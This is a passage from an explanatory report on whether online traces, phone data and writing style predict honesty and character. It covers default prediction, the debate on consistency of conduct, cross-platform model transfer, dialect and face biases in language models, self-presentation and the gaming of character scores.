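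Phone records can also predict repayment. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) matched call records from a South American phone company to repayment of credit the company had extended. The fifth of customers with the highest predicted risk were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth with the lowest. For people with short financial histories, phone records gave better predictions than credit bureau data, even in tests on a different period. The model worked about as well for people with no financial history.

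These results are much stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments that traces can predict conduct, because the samples are large, the outcome has real consequences, and the researchers tested their models on people or periods not used in training.

### Why default is not dishonesty

A borrower can default without deceiving or cheating anyone, for example after losing a job, falling ill or misjudging what they could afford. Berg and colleagues suggest that some of their ten facts reflect income and others character or reputation, but most of the patterns also have explanations that don't involve bad character.

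| Trace | Default rate | Comparison | Possible explanation without dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android device | 1.79% | 1.07% for Apple's iOS | Lower income |
| Yahoo email address | 1.96% | 0.51% for T-Online, a paid service | Lower income |
| Order placed at night | 1.97% | 0.94% overall | Impulse buying or shift work |
| Arrival through a paid advertisement | 1.11% | 0.64% through sites such as price comparison services | Advertising that tempts people to overspend |
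| Error in the email address | 5.09% | 0.94% overall | Emailed reminders that never arrive |

The shop identified only 10% to 15% of defaults as fraud. Some of the other defaulters may also have been dishonest, choosing not to pay when they could. The collection agency eventually recovered the full amount in about 40% of cases, but those customers may have paid late because they were short of cash, disorganised or unwilling.

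Dishonest people often pay their bills, because defaulting can bring debt collectors and a bad credit record. In a hypothetical shop with 10,000 customers, 500 are dishonest. If 4% of the dishonest customers and 0.8% of the honest ones default, there are 20 dishonest defaulters and 76 honest ones. A dishonest customer is five times as likely to default, yet most defaulters are honest. Even a model that predicted perfectly who would default would flag those 76 honest people and miss 480 dishonest ones. Its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.07 with dishonesty.

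Netzer and colleagues found that defaulters' loan requests resembled the writing of liars in earlier research, for example by using more words about other people and fewer about themselves. They explicitly do not claim that the defaulters meant to deceive anyone. They think the style may reflect borrowers' doubts about repaying, and they note that people are often sincerely too optimistic. Still, the resemblance may make the wording of loan requests seem closer to character, and American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* told readers that a borrower's sob story might be a sign of intent to deceive.

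The supposed signs of lying are also unreliable. Kecht and colleagues cite a study that used them to tell liars from truth-tellers and classified 67% of people correctly. Truthful people often use "I" more than liars do, but Netzer and colleagues cite research in which fake hotel reviews used it more than genuine ones. Many of the other words that predicted default described hardship, such as "divorce", "child support" and "payday loan". The requests date from April 2007 to October 2008, and borrowers had up to three years to repay, so many payments fell due during a severe recession. Someone who wrote about a divorce in 2008 and then lost their job could default even if everything they had written was true.

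A lender can profit from these predictions without knowing why they work. In a simulation, Netzer and colleagues picked the 1,000 most promising loans of $1,000 each, with and without using the text. Using the text earned $57,571 more on the $1 million invested. The gain comes from slightly better choices across many loans, so the lender doesn't have to be right about any particular borrower. Even among the furniture shop's customers who used Android and a Yahoo address, a group with a very high default rate, about 96% did not default.

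To show that a model that predicts default also detects dishonesty, a lender would need to test it against an outcome that depends less on being able to pay. It could separate proven fraud from other defaults, or check whether customers with similar incomes report an accidental refund. It would also need to compare people who had the same opportunity to cheat. Until someone has done this, a model that predicts default from a cheap phone may help a furniture shop decide which customers to let pay later, but it gives no reason to think that people with expensive phones are more honest.

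## Checking whether conduct in one setting predicts conduct in another

A furniture shop that uses a model to predict who will pay can test the model against whether its own customers pay. A parent who judges a babysitter by her posts has to assume that someone who is considerate online will also be considerate when looking after a crying child. That assumption depends on consistency across situations, which is the degree to which people keep their rank order on a kind of conduct from one setting to another. If the most honest people in one setting are only average in the next, even a perfect record of conduct in the first will be of little use for predicting conduct in the second.

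### Schoolchildren with a chance to cheat

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did the classic research on this question in the 1920s and published it as *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928 to 1930). They gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in class, at home, in games and in athletic contests. For example, a child could change answers while marking their own test or report a better athletic result than they had achieved.

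Later writers usually put the average correlation between two of these honesty tests at about 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, a child who scored in the more honest half on one test had about a 57% chance of doing so on another. Children were more consistent on tests that closely resembled each other. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was a collection of habits, each tied to particular situations, rather than a single trait.

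### The argument that most people lack character

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that the same was true of personality in general. He observed that measures of a trait seldom correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later turned such findings against the idea of moral character itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out their argument roughly as follows:

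1. If most people had broad traits such as honesty or compassion, systematic observation would show them behaving accordingly in the many different situations that call for it.
2. Systematic observation does not show this.
3. Most people therefore do not have such traits.

Harman and Doris supported the second premise mainly with experiments about helping. In one, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. In another, 70% of people who were alone went to help a woman who seemed to have been hurt in the next room, compared with 7% of those who were with a stranger who ignored her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lack of Character* reports a third, in which 63% of people with time to spare stopped for someone who seemed to be in distress, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry.

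Harman suggested in 1999 that there might be no such thing as character. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, wrote that "people typically lack character", but he accepts that people may behave the same way over time in very similar situations. He calls the dispositions behind this "local" traits. Metapsychology's review of Doris's 2002 book, *Lack of Character*, gives two examples, honesty about excess change and honesty on tax returns. Doris denies that having one of these traits makes it likely that a person has the other. On his view, a trace might reveal a local trait, but a developer would be wrong to label that trait "honesty".

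The helping experiments support the second premise less than they appear to. Later researchers had trouble repeating the dime result. More importantly, the experimenters observed each person in only one condition, so the results can't show whether people keep their rank order in helpfulness across conditions. The few who helped without finding a dime may also have been the people most likely to help after finding one. The experiments do show that a different situation can change how almost everyone behaves, and that someone who ignores the situation will predict conduct badly.

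Defenders of Aristotle reply instead that he never expected virtue to be common. This may be enough to defend his ethics, but a character score doesn't need anyone to be virtuous in his sense. *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of Doris's 2002 book, describes a virtue as something people can confidently expect to see even in unfavourable situations. A score could be useful under a much weaker condition, that some people are honest more often than others across the situations that matter to the user.

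Rachana Kamtekar, another critic, argues that conduct can look inconsistent to an observer but make sense given the person's own values and goals. Someone may copy films without paying because they consider it harmless, yet never lie to a friend. An observer who treats both as tests of honesty will find this person inconsistent. This is a reasonable defence of the person's character, but it means a developer would need to know what each person counts as dishonest before using one act to predict the other.

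### Averages and single acts

In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that researchers had been correlating single acts, which depend heavily on chance. A normally honest child might cheat once because of a headache or a friend's dare. Epstein showed that people look much more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions, a method called aggregation.

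If every pair of acts correlates at *r*, the reliability of an average of *n* acts is

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For ten acts that correlate 0.23 with one another, this is 2.3/3.07, or about 0.75. The average of ten acts would therefore correlate 0.75 with the average of another ten. The improvement is much smaller when the aim is to predict the next single act, because averaging past acts removes the chance influences on them but not on the next one. The correlation is then

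√(0.75 × 0.23) ≈ 0.41

| What is known | What it predicts | Correlation | Chance that someone in the top half is also in the top half on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act | One other act | 0.23 | 57% |
| Average of ten acts | The next single act | 0.41 | 64% |
| Average of unlimited acts | The next single act | 0.48 | 66% |
| Average of ten acts | Average of ten other acts | 0.75 | 77% |

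Epstein and Doris can thus both be right about the same data. A long record of a sitter's past acts could help a parent a great deal in predicting her average patience over fifty evenings, but a thousand acts wouldn't be much better than ten for predicting whether she will lose her temper this Friday.

William Fleeson's account of traits explains how both can be true. In *Toward a structure- and process-integrated view of personality* (2001), he proposed treating a trait as the whole distribution of a person's behaviour over time. A patient person is sometimes impatient, but less often than other people. Suppose two sitters differ in average patience by as much as each typically varies from evening to evening (one standard deviation). The sitter who is more patient on average would show more patience than the other on about 76% of evenings, but her average over 25 evenings would be higher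 more than 99% of the time.

*How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* studied general personality in daily life. Differences between people accounted for only 31% to 55% of the variance in trait-related behaviour, and the rest was variation within each person. Yet people's average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated at 0.93 or more from one week to the next.

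The formula assumes that any two acts are equally closely related, but acts in the same setting usually resemble each other more than acts in different ones. Suppose two acts correlate 0.5 if they come from the same setting and 0.1 if they don't. The average of a million acts from one setting would then correlate 0.14 with a single act in a new setting, while the average of ten acts, each from a different setting, would correlate 0.23. Ten observations of a sitter, each in a different setting, such as at work, at home or with friends, could therefore predict her conduct in a new setting better than her entire posting history.

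### Cheating tasks up to three years apart

Recent experiments have found much more consistency than Hartshorne and May did. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) gave a diverse sample of 1,916 people up to three cheating tasks, as much as three years apart. The tasks were a coin toss, a lottery, and a "mind game", in which participants make a prediction in their heads and then report whether it came true. The researchers also varied the size of the reward for lying and whether it was money or a way out of tedious work. Dishonesty was strongly consistent in most cases, and it was also related to people's Honesty-Humility scores.

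Simple correlations would have hidden much of this consistency, because some honest people win by luck. Suppose that 26% of people are dishonest, as Heck and colleagues estimated, and that the same people lie in two coin-toss tasks. The reports in the two tasks would correlate at only about 0.21. Thielmann and colleagues therefore developed a statistical model that separates lying from luck. The example shows that single tests can correlate at only about 0.2 even when the underlying conduct is completely consistent, but it doesn't account for Hartshorne and May's result, because their tests worked differently.

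Two features of the study limit what it can establish. A chart of the results for all three tasks covers 796 people, so many participants apparently missed at least one task. Those who keep returning may be more consistent than those who drop out. The tasks also shared a basic structure, in which participants had a private chance to lie for gain. Thielmann told the Max Planck Society that earlier researchers had found little consistency because they compared very different situations, and she warned against assuming that a result generalises from one situation to another.

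### Recording everyday kindness

Cheating for a small prize is an unusual act, and how people treat others each day may be more relevant to a parent. In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) measured this with a small wearable device that recorded for up to 50 seconds every few minutes. Doris is the philosopher who had argued against broad traits. Assistants listened to more than 19,000 recordings from 186 people and noted 14 kinds of behaviour, including showing affection, offering help, blaming and criticising.

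Among 73 healthy adults who wore the device on two weekends about ten weeks apart, the frequencies of these kind and unkind behaviours correlated at 0.52 on average between the two weekends. The behaviours were about as stable as habits with no moral content, such as how often people used prepositions and numbers, which correlated at 0.45.

But the correlations vary widely around the average, and some of the highest are doubtful. Offering help correlated at 0.83 across the two weekends, but the assistants agreed so little about what counted as help that their averaged ratings had a reliability of only 0.27. If their errors had been independent between weekends, the correlation could not have been much above 0.27. However, the same assistants coded both weekends for each participant, so an assistant who counted help generously would have raised that person's figures both times.

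The results for affection and criticism are more convincing. The assistants agreed well about both, and how often people expressed each correlated at 0.58 between the two weekends. The assistants agreed even more about gratitude, but how often people expressed it on one weekend was almost unrelated to how often they did on the other (0.05). A developer therefore can't assume that every behaviour that sounds like a virtue reflects a lasting disposition.

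These results also don't show that people behave the same way in different situations. Bollich and colleagues did not separate behaviour by setting, and they note that stable situations could produce stable behaviour. For example, a woman who lives with a difficult brother might criticise him every weekend but stop if she moved out. The recorder also couldn't detect silent acts such as cheating.

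### From economic games to the world outside

In a 2014 study of more than 1,400 people, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand reported that those who were generous in one economic game tended to be generous in others, including games played an average of 124 days apart. They called this general willingness to give something up for others' benefit the "cooperative phenotype". Generosity in the games also predicted how people described their own cooperation and how much effort they put into a helpful task that was not a game. It did not predict willingness to punish people who broke norms, even though such punishment can also benefit a group.

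Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared people's choices in several laboratory games with how the same people responded to requests for help or donations in the field, and with their reports of past behaviour. Choices in the games explained both poorly.

The difference between these two studies probably has two causes. First, responding to a request for help is a single act, which no measure can predict very well. If single acts of helping correlate 0.23 with one another and the games have a reliability of 0.75, helping and game behavior could not correlate above about 0.41 even if both reflected the same trait. Second, the situations have less in common. The rules of a game state exactly what each choice costs and who benefits, whereas someone who meets a stranger asking for help may be late, embarrassed or suspicious. The second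 cause also fits the research on honesty, since Thielmann and colleagues kept the structure of the temptation constant while Hartshorne and May varied it widely.

The newer evidence therefore counts against the claim that there is no such thing as character. It counts less against Doris's claim about local traits, although some of those traits are evidently broader than his examples suggest. A person's willingness to lie for private gain carried over between different tasks and rewards. The cheating tasks can't show whether it also extends to lying on a tax return or to an employer.

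### People choose their situations

Experimenters usually assign people to situations, but in ordinary life people choose many of their own. In *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (2021), Houdek, Bahník and colleagues tested whether dishonest people seek out chances to cheat. In their first experiment, 622 Czech and Chinese participants guessed whether dice rolls would be odd or even, and could earn money for correct guesses. In one version they entered each guess before the roll, so they couldn't cheat. In the other they only reported afterwards whether they had guessed correctly.

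Everyone played ten rolls of each version, one that allowed cheating and one that prevented it. Some participants could then choose a version for the final round, and about 30% of them chose the one that allowed cheating. In the earlier round where cheating was possible, these people had claimed an average of 6.56 correct guesses, compared with 5.41 for those who chose the other version and 5 expected by chance. In the final round, those who chose the cheating version claimed an average of 7.33, whereas people randomly assigned to it claimed about 6.

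In a second experiment, Houdek and colleagues charged a fee to enter the version that allowed cheating. Fewer people chose it, but those who did cheated more. Telling participants that few others had chosen it made them more likely to choose it, though the researchers had intended the opposite.

People's choice of settings can make their conduct in daily life look more consistent than it would if they had no control over their circumstances. A dishonest person may keep taking jobs where nobody checks the till, and an honest person may avoid them. A model could then predict conduct fairly well while people stay in the settings they have chosen. If an employer moves staff to new posts, or a babysitter takes the only job available, there is less reason to expect the prediction to hold.

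A job advertised as having little supervision may attract a higher proportion of dishonest people than a researcher would find among volunteers. A model tested on volunteers could then underestimate how many applicants would steal, even if it correctly ranks them by how likely they are to steal.

### From online conduct to offline conduct

Researchers have hardly tested whether people's existing digital traces predict their moral conduct offline. For now, the best guide is how closely the situation that produced the traces resembles the one being predicted. The examples below are hypotheses for a developer to test, and they become less plausible as the differences in the last column grow.

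| Online conduct | Similar offline conduct | Important differences |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting faults in second-hand goods for sale | Telling a buyer face to face about a fault | Reviews and refunds may punish dishonest online sellers |
| Cancelling on friends at the last minute | Failing to turn up for work | An employee may lose pay or the job |
| Insulting strangers in comments | Insulting strangers in the street | A stranger in the street can identify the speaker and respond |
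| Replying patiently to a difficult relative | Staying patient with a difficult child | A writer can put the phone down and reply later |

People's relationship to each other may matter as much as the medium. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris himself thought that people might behave more consistently towards those close to them than towards strangers. Affectionate messages to friends may therefore be good evidence of how someone will treat those friends next year. But *Moral Character* notes that people wouldn't call someone honest if she told her friends the truth but consistently lied to her parents and teachers. A model that has only her messages to friends can't distinguish her from someone who is honest with everyone.

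The babysitter's most informative traces would be those most closely related to the job, such as messages in which she arranged earlier sittings and dealt with problems, though even these show only what she told the parents.

### Moving a model between platforms

A developer also needs to know whether a model trained on one platform works on another. Researchers have tested this mostly for mood, stress and general personality. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, compared Facebook posts and text messages from the same 120 Americans. On Facebook, people wrote more about leisure and pleasant feelings, while in text messages they made plans, thanked each other and said "okay". The researchers then applied models that others had trained on Facebook posts to both kinds of text. The table shows the results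 for the models based on words and topics.

| Estimate | Facebook posts | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Age (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Sex (share correct) | 91% | 80% |
| Depression (correlation) | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Life satisfaction (correlation) | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Stress (correlation) | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Only the drops in accuracy for age and sex were statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the models transferred well. But 120 people are too few to show that accuracy stayed the same. When the researchers used newer models based on embeddings, the correlation for depression fell from 0.25 to 0.08. This drop was not significant either, but the true correlation for text messages could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.10 to 0.26. Participants typically wrote over three times as many words on Facebook as in text messages, so some of the loss may come from having less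 text rather than from the change of platform.

Liu and colleagues also trained new models on one kind of text and tested them on the other. Some did better than models trained and tested on the same platform. For stress, a model trained on text messages reached 0.38 on Facebook posts, while one trained on Facebook posts reached only 0.24. The likely reason is that the first model's training and test texts came from the same people, so it could learn that a particular person's favourite words went with high stress and then find those words in that person's posts. The same-platform tests were harder and fairer because the researchers left the person being tested out of the training data.

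How much accuracy a model loses on another platform depends partly on its features. In *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress using Social Media* (2018), models trained on Facebook lost about 5% of their accuracy overall when applied to Twitter, but models based on topics lost about 50%. Pang and colleagues also used topics and found a correlation of 0.22 for honesty. If that correlation fell by half on another platform, it would be 0.11, or about 1% of the variance.

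Novikov and colleagues describe several further tests of models trained on one source and applied to another. Between Facebook posts and transcribed speech, accuracy fell from 67% to 60% in one direction and from 61% to 53% in the other, which was still no worse than the baseline. Models of stress and empathy worked better when trained on Twitter and applied to Facebook than the reverse. Of the traits in these tests, empathy is the closest to a moral one.

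In another case, researchers trained a model on forum posts that psychology students had rated for personality, then tested it on texts from people who had rated themselves. Its errors were larger than if it had given everyone the average score. A model that ranks people well can still produce errors this large if it scores everyone too high. For example, if each prediction were exactly 1.2 standard deviations too high, the ranking would be perfect, but the squared error would be 44% larger than that from using the average.

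A shift in scores between platforms matters when a service uses a fixed cut-off. Liu and colleagues found that contractions such as "I'm" influenced the depression estimates more in text messages, where people use them more often. This habit could raise nearly everyone's score on one platform without changing how people rank. A company that had chosen its cut-off on Facebook would then flag far more people when it switched to text messages. It would need to set a new cut-off using text-message users whose questionnaire answers or conduct it already knew.

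Predicting personality well on two platforms separately doesn't show that a model trained on one would work on the other. In *I Know Where You Are Coming From* (2020), text predicted personality about equally well on Facebook and Twitter, but each platform had its own models, which could have relied on different words.

### From small stakes to large ones

Most cheating experiments involve a few euros, whereas an employer may be hiring someone to look after a company's accounts. Thielmann and colleagues varied the size of the reward and still found strong consistency in most cases, but researchers can't offer hundreds of people a life-changing sum to see who would lie to get it.

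Even if everyone had a fixed price above which they would cheat, their conduct under small temptations would not reliably predict their conduct under large ones. In an invented example with 100 such people, 26 cheat for €5, and 60 cheat for €5,000, including the same 26. So 34 of the 74 people who were honest about €5 (46%) would cheat for €5,000. Conduct at the two levels would correlate at only 0.48, even though the ranking of people by their price had not changed.

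In this example, cheating for a small sum is strong evidence that a person would cheat for a larger one, but honesty about a small sum is much weaker evidence of honesty about a larger one. Real people may not have a fixed sum above which they cheat. Someone may consider a false coin-toss report a harmless joke and still return a lost wallet full of cash, or may cheat for €5 but avoid serious theft for fear of prison. An employer choosing someone to manage its accounts would learn more from audited records of how candidates had handled large sums than from years of honest choices online with little money at stake.

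## Checking for group bias, self-presentation and faking

A character score that predicts honesty in the setting where a developer tested it may still partly reflect the group a person belongs to, the impression they want to make, or their efforts to raise the score.

### When the same score means different things

Measurement invariance means that the same score stands for the same level of the trait in every group. If *S* is the score, *T* the person's true level of the trait and *G* their group, it requires at least that

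E(*S* | *T*, *G*) = E(*S* | *T*)

In words, people who are equally honest should get the same score on average, whatever their group.

A model can fail by scoring a whole group too low. Suppose honesty scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a service rejects the 16% of people who score more than 1 point below the average. If the model takes half a point off everyone who writes in a certain dialect, the service will reject 31% of them, even if they are as honest as everyone else.

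A score can also predict character in one group and not in another. If it correlates 0.22 with honesty among Americans and zero among Nigerians, and 90% of the people tested are American, the overall correlation will still be about 0.20. A developer who checks only the overall figure won't notice that the score fails for Nigerians.

A gap between two groups' average scores does not prove bias, because the groups may really differ in the trait. To test for bias, the developer has to compare people from different groups who have the same level of the trait, but can only measure that level imperfectly. Suppose one group's true honesty is on average half a standard deviation higher than another's, and the honesty questionnaire used to match people has a reliability of 0.74. Members of the two groups with the same questionnaire result will still differ in true honesty by about 0.13 standard deviations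 on average (0.26 × 0.5). Even an unbiased score would show a small gap between them, so the analysis has to allow for the questionnaire's measurement error. The questionnaire may also be biased, for example if people in one country are more reluctant to praise themselves.

### Sex, age and nationality

Removing sex, age and nationality from the data may not prevent group bias. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found that an LLM can often infer these traits from the remaining data, and that its mistakes fall mostly on certain groups. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people directly stated facts such as their age or sex, and asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer each person's sex, age bracket and country from the rest.

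The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. Overall, it was right about sex roughly 76% of the time, compared with 66% for a program that always answered "man". It recognised 95% of the users in India, 75% of those in Nigeria and 53% of those in Pakistan, often placing the others in the United States or Britain. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

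Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations. The model tended to treat technical topics as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and contemporary interests as young. An LLM's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but these assumptions fit the errors well.

The study tested guesses about demographics, not character, but its findings matter when a character model relies partly on group averages. If women rate themselves as kinder than men do on average, such a model will misclassify a woman who asks ChatGPT about Linux as male and give her the lower male average. A newer model might guess people's sex more accurately, but it could then rely even more on group averages and less on what each person has done. LLMs' judgements of whom to trust can also be more consistently biased across demographic traits than people's, according to Hebrew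 University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026).

### Dialect

Translating a text into another dialect does not change its writer's character, so if the translation changes the score, the score depends on something other than character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used this principle to test 12 versions of five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. For example, one tweet begins "I be so happy" and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

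The models associated African American English with more negative words. Hofmann and colleagues also asked them to judge imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Some of the tweets were not matched for meaning, so differences in topic may have contributed, although the matched and unmatched sets gave similar results overall. No court would convict someone over an unrelated tweet, but a service that rates a babysitter's character from her posts asks a model to make a similar judgment.

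Asking a model directly about a group won't reveal this problem. When the researchers asked about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable descriptions. Training with human feedback had improved these answers without clearly changing the models' associations with dialect.

Later studies have found the same kind of bias in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate two dialect versions of the same tweets on 12 traits, such as politeness and aggression. The gap between dialects grew when a model rated both versions together, though not consistently across variants of LLaMA, one of the models. A parent who pastes two babysitters' posts into one prompt may therefore get a more biased comparison than one who asks about each sitter separately. The researchers also trained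 LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both versions the same ratings. This reduced the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but less reliably when it compared them.

None of those 12 traits was honesty. Abdullah and Orji (2026) came closer to testing it in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, which asked ten models to describe possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. In the tenant test, the models were less likely to use "trustworthy" and "reliable" after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard American English. They were about 68% more likely to use "corrupt" after Nigerian Pidgin. The models described tenants who wrote in standard Nigerian English slightly more favourably than those who wrote in standard American English, so prejudice against Nigerians cannot be the whole explanation.

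However, the evidence is weaker than the 68% suggests. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with ones that differed in trivial ways, such as liking red instead of blue, the models' word choices shifted almost as much. Nigerian Pidgin also increased the likelihood of "reliable" more than that of "unreliable". Some of the effect may therefore come from difficulty processing an unfamiliar dialect rather than from a consistent stereotype.

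The problem also occurs in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 70B associated dialect speakers with words for being uneducated. Naming the dialect produced more bias than showing the model a text written in it, and Kondapally and colleagues found the same for African American English. A user who names a candidate's dialect in the hope of fairer treatment could therefore increase the model's bias.

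### Faces

Current LLMs can process the photos that online profiles usually include. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered to look more or less trustworthy to people. GPT-4o chose the more trustworthy-looking face in 73% of 600 trials. The figure was 97% for the most different pairs and 53%, no better than chance, for the most similar. The faces were not of real people, so GPT-4o could not have detected anyone's character.

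GPT-4o also answered when the researchers asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, and picked the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time. The researchers tested newer models only on judgements related to competence, where GPT-5 chose the expected face 94% of the time and GPT-4o 88%. In all these tests the model had to choose between two people from their faces alone, so the results do not show how much a photo would influence a score based mainly on posts.

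The difference between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy caused problems for a study of paintings. In *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe*, Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm to imitate people's first impressions of faces and applied it to 1,962 English portraits dating from 1505 to 2016. The trustworthiness ratings rose over time, and the researchers suggested that trust in society had risen too. As one check on the algorithm, they confirmed that it rated younger, feminine and happy faces as more trustworthy, as people do. This shows that the algorithm imitates first impressions well, but the same pattern would be a bias against older men who don't smile if the algorithm were used to measure actual trustworthiness.

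Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, replied that the algorithm automated physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the body and especially the face. They pointed out that its ratings of real faces correlated only 0.22 with people's ratings, so it was a poor imitation even of human judgment. Safra and colleagues had also trained it entirely on white faces, so it could misjudge people of other races. In an *Author Correction* (2022), they replaced "trustworthiness" with "perceived trustworthiness" throughout and stated that the algorithm does not measure how trustworthy anyone is.

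An assessor can test for this bias by changing the photo and nothing else. *StylisticBias*, a set of test images, applies this method to 500 generated faces, with about 50 versions of each, every one with a single visual feature changed. It would be unwise to rely on models to refuse such judgements, because *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that they often comply with requests to alter images of faces to fit ideas about traits such as criminality, and that whether they comply can vary from one attempt to the next.

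### What people show an audience

Most people who sat for a portrait wanted to look good in it. *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* (Guillou, Safra and Baumard, 2023) describes a portrait as an exercise in impression management, or trying to control what others think of you. People also do this when they post online. *Am I who I say I am?* (Hall and Caton, 2017) cites a study of 3.9 million Facebook users in which 71% censored themselves, for example by deleting something they had typed.

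A score can still be useful when people present themselves favorably. Suppose the kindness people display online is their real kindness plus some exaggeration. As with exaggerated self-ratings, this does not change how people rank if everyone exaggerates by the same amount, and it distorts the ranking most if the least kind people exaggerate the most. In an intermediate case, where exaggeration varies as much as real kindness and is unrelated to it, displayed kindness will correlate 0.71 (1/√2) with real kindness.

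Wu and Zheng (2019), in *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, tested how accurate impressions are when people manage how they present themselves. They collected the 20 most recent status updates from each of 123 Chinese students and removed names, profile pictures and friends' comments. Between 14 and 16 other students rated each writer on the Big Five. Correlations between the average ratings and the writers' self-ratings ranged from 0.17 for conscientiousness to 0.27 for extraversion and neuroticism, and the correlation for agreeableness was 0.23.

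A week after providing their updates, the writers reported how they wanted to come across. They wanted to seem more conscientious and open than they thought they were but, surprisingly, also less agreeable and more neurotic. These wishes hardly affected the raters. When Wu and Zheng used both self-ratings and desired impressions to predict how agreeable the raters found someone, the self-rating had a weight of 0.23 and the desired impression had a weight of 0.03.

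The students were posting for friends who knew them offline and would have noticed an obvious pretence, and no job depended on their posts. Wu and Zheng also measured accuracy against self-ratings, so raters could score well by agreeing with a student's mistaken self-image. Most importantly, the study did not cover honesty. Dishonest people may be more willing than others to create a false impression, so the worst case is more plausible for honesty than for extraversion.

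Hall and Caton classified the Big Five traits of 509 paid online workers with an average accuracy of 74.6%, but their model used survey answers as well as Facebook posts. The result therefore can't show how much the posts alone reveal about a person's character.

A better test for honesty would follow Wu and Zheng's design but replace self-ratings with the average rating of several acquaintances who know the person mainly offline. If the impression people wanted to make still predicted their scores among those whom acquaintances rated equally honest, the score would be partly measuring self-presentation. Developers could also compare public posts with private messages from the same people, where they have less reason to impress a wide audience.

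### Changing traces to raise a score

People who know that a score will affect them have a stronger reason to try to influence it. In the Munich experiment on cooperation, a €10 bonus for seeming cooperative made questionnaire-based predictions misleading. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) treat this as a game in *Strategic Classification*. An organisation chooses a rule for classifying people, who then change their behaviour if they gain more than they lose by doing so. The organisation should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after people have responded to it, which may not be the most accurate rule for existing data.

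Suppose patient babysitters normally write six friendly comments a week and impatient ones write two. An app approves anyone who writes at least four, and this rule separates the two groups perfectly in old data. Approval is worth $20 a week to every sitter, and each extra comment takes $5 worth of effort. Once the sitters learn the rule, the impatient ones write two extra comments a week, putting in $10 worth of effort to gain $20, and the app approves everybody.

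The app could respond by requiring seven comments. Impatient sitters would give up because they would have to spend $25 to gain $20. The score would again distinguish patient sitters from impatient ones, but every patient sitter would have to spend $5 on writing one extra comment. The table shows what happens as comments become cheaper to write.

| Cost of an extra comment | Lowest requirement that keeps out impatient sitters | Weekly cost to each patient sitter |
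|---|---|---|
| $5 | 7 comments | $5 |
| $1 | 23 comments | $17 |
| Nothing | None | Not applicable |

When comments take no effort to write, no requirement can separate the two groups. A score is therefore harder to fake when it depends on traces that are hard to change, such as years of paying bills on time. Some efforts to raise a score are also welcome, since a person who starts paying bills on time for that reason has become a more reliable payer, but writing friendly comments doesn't make anyone more patient with children.

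Keeping the rule secret slows this process but does not stop it, because applicants can compare results and experiment. Secrecy also favours applicants with inside information and makes it harder for a rejected person to challenge a mistake. Another defence is to use only traces from before people knew about the score, though they can still delete old posts.

A developer could measure how much faking weakens the score's predictions by telling a random half of a group of volunteers that a high score will earn them money, waiting a few months, and comparing how well the score predicts conduct in each half. Testing the model on old data can't show this, however large the dataset, because nobody in it was trying to raise their score.

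### Writing with AI help

LLMs have made polished writing nearly effortless. The best evidence of the effect comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. They used an LLM to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant spent applying.

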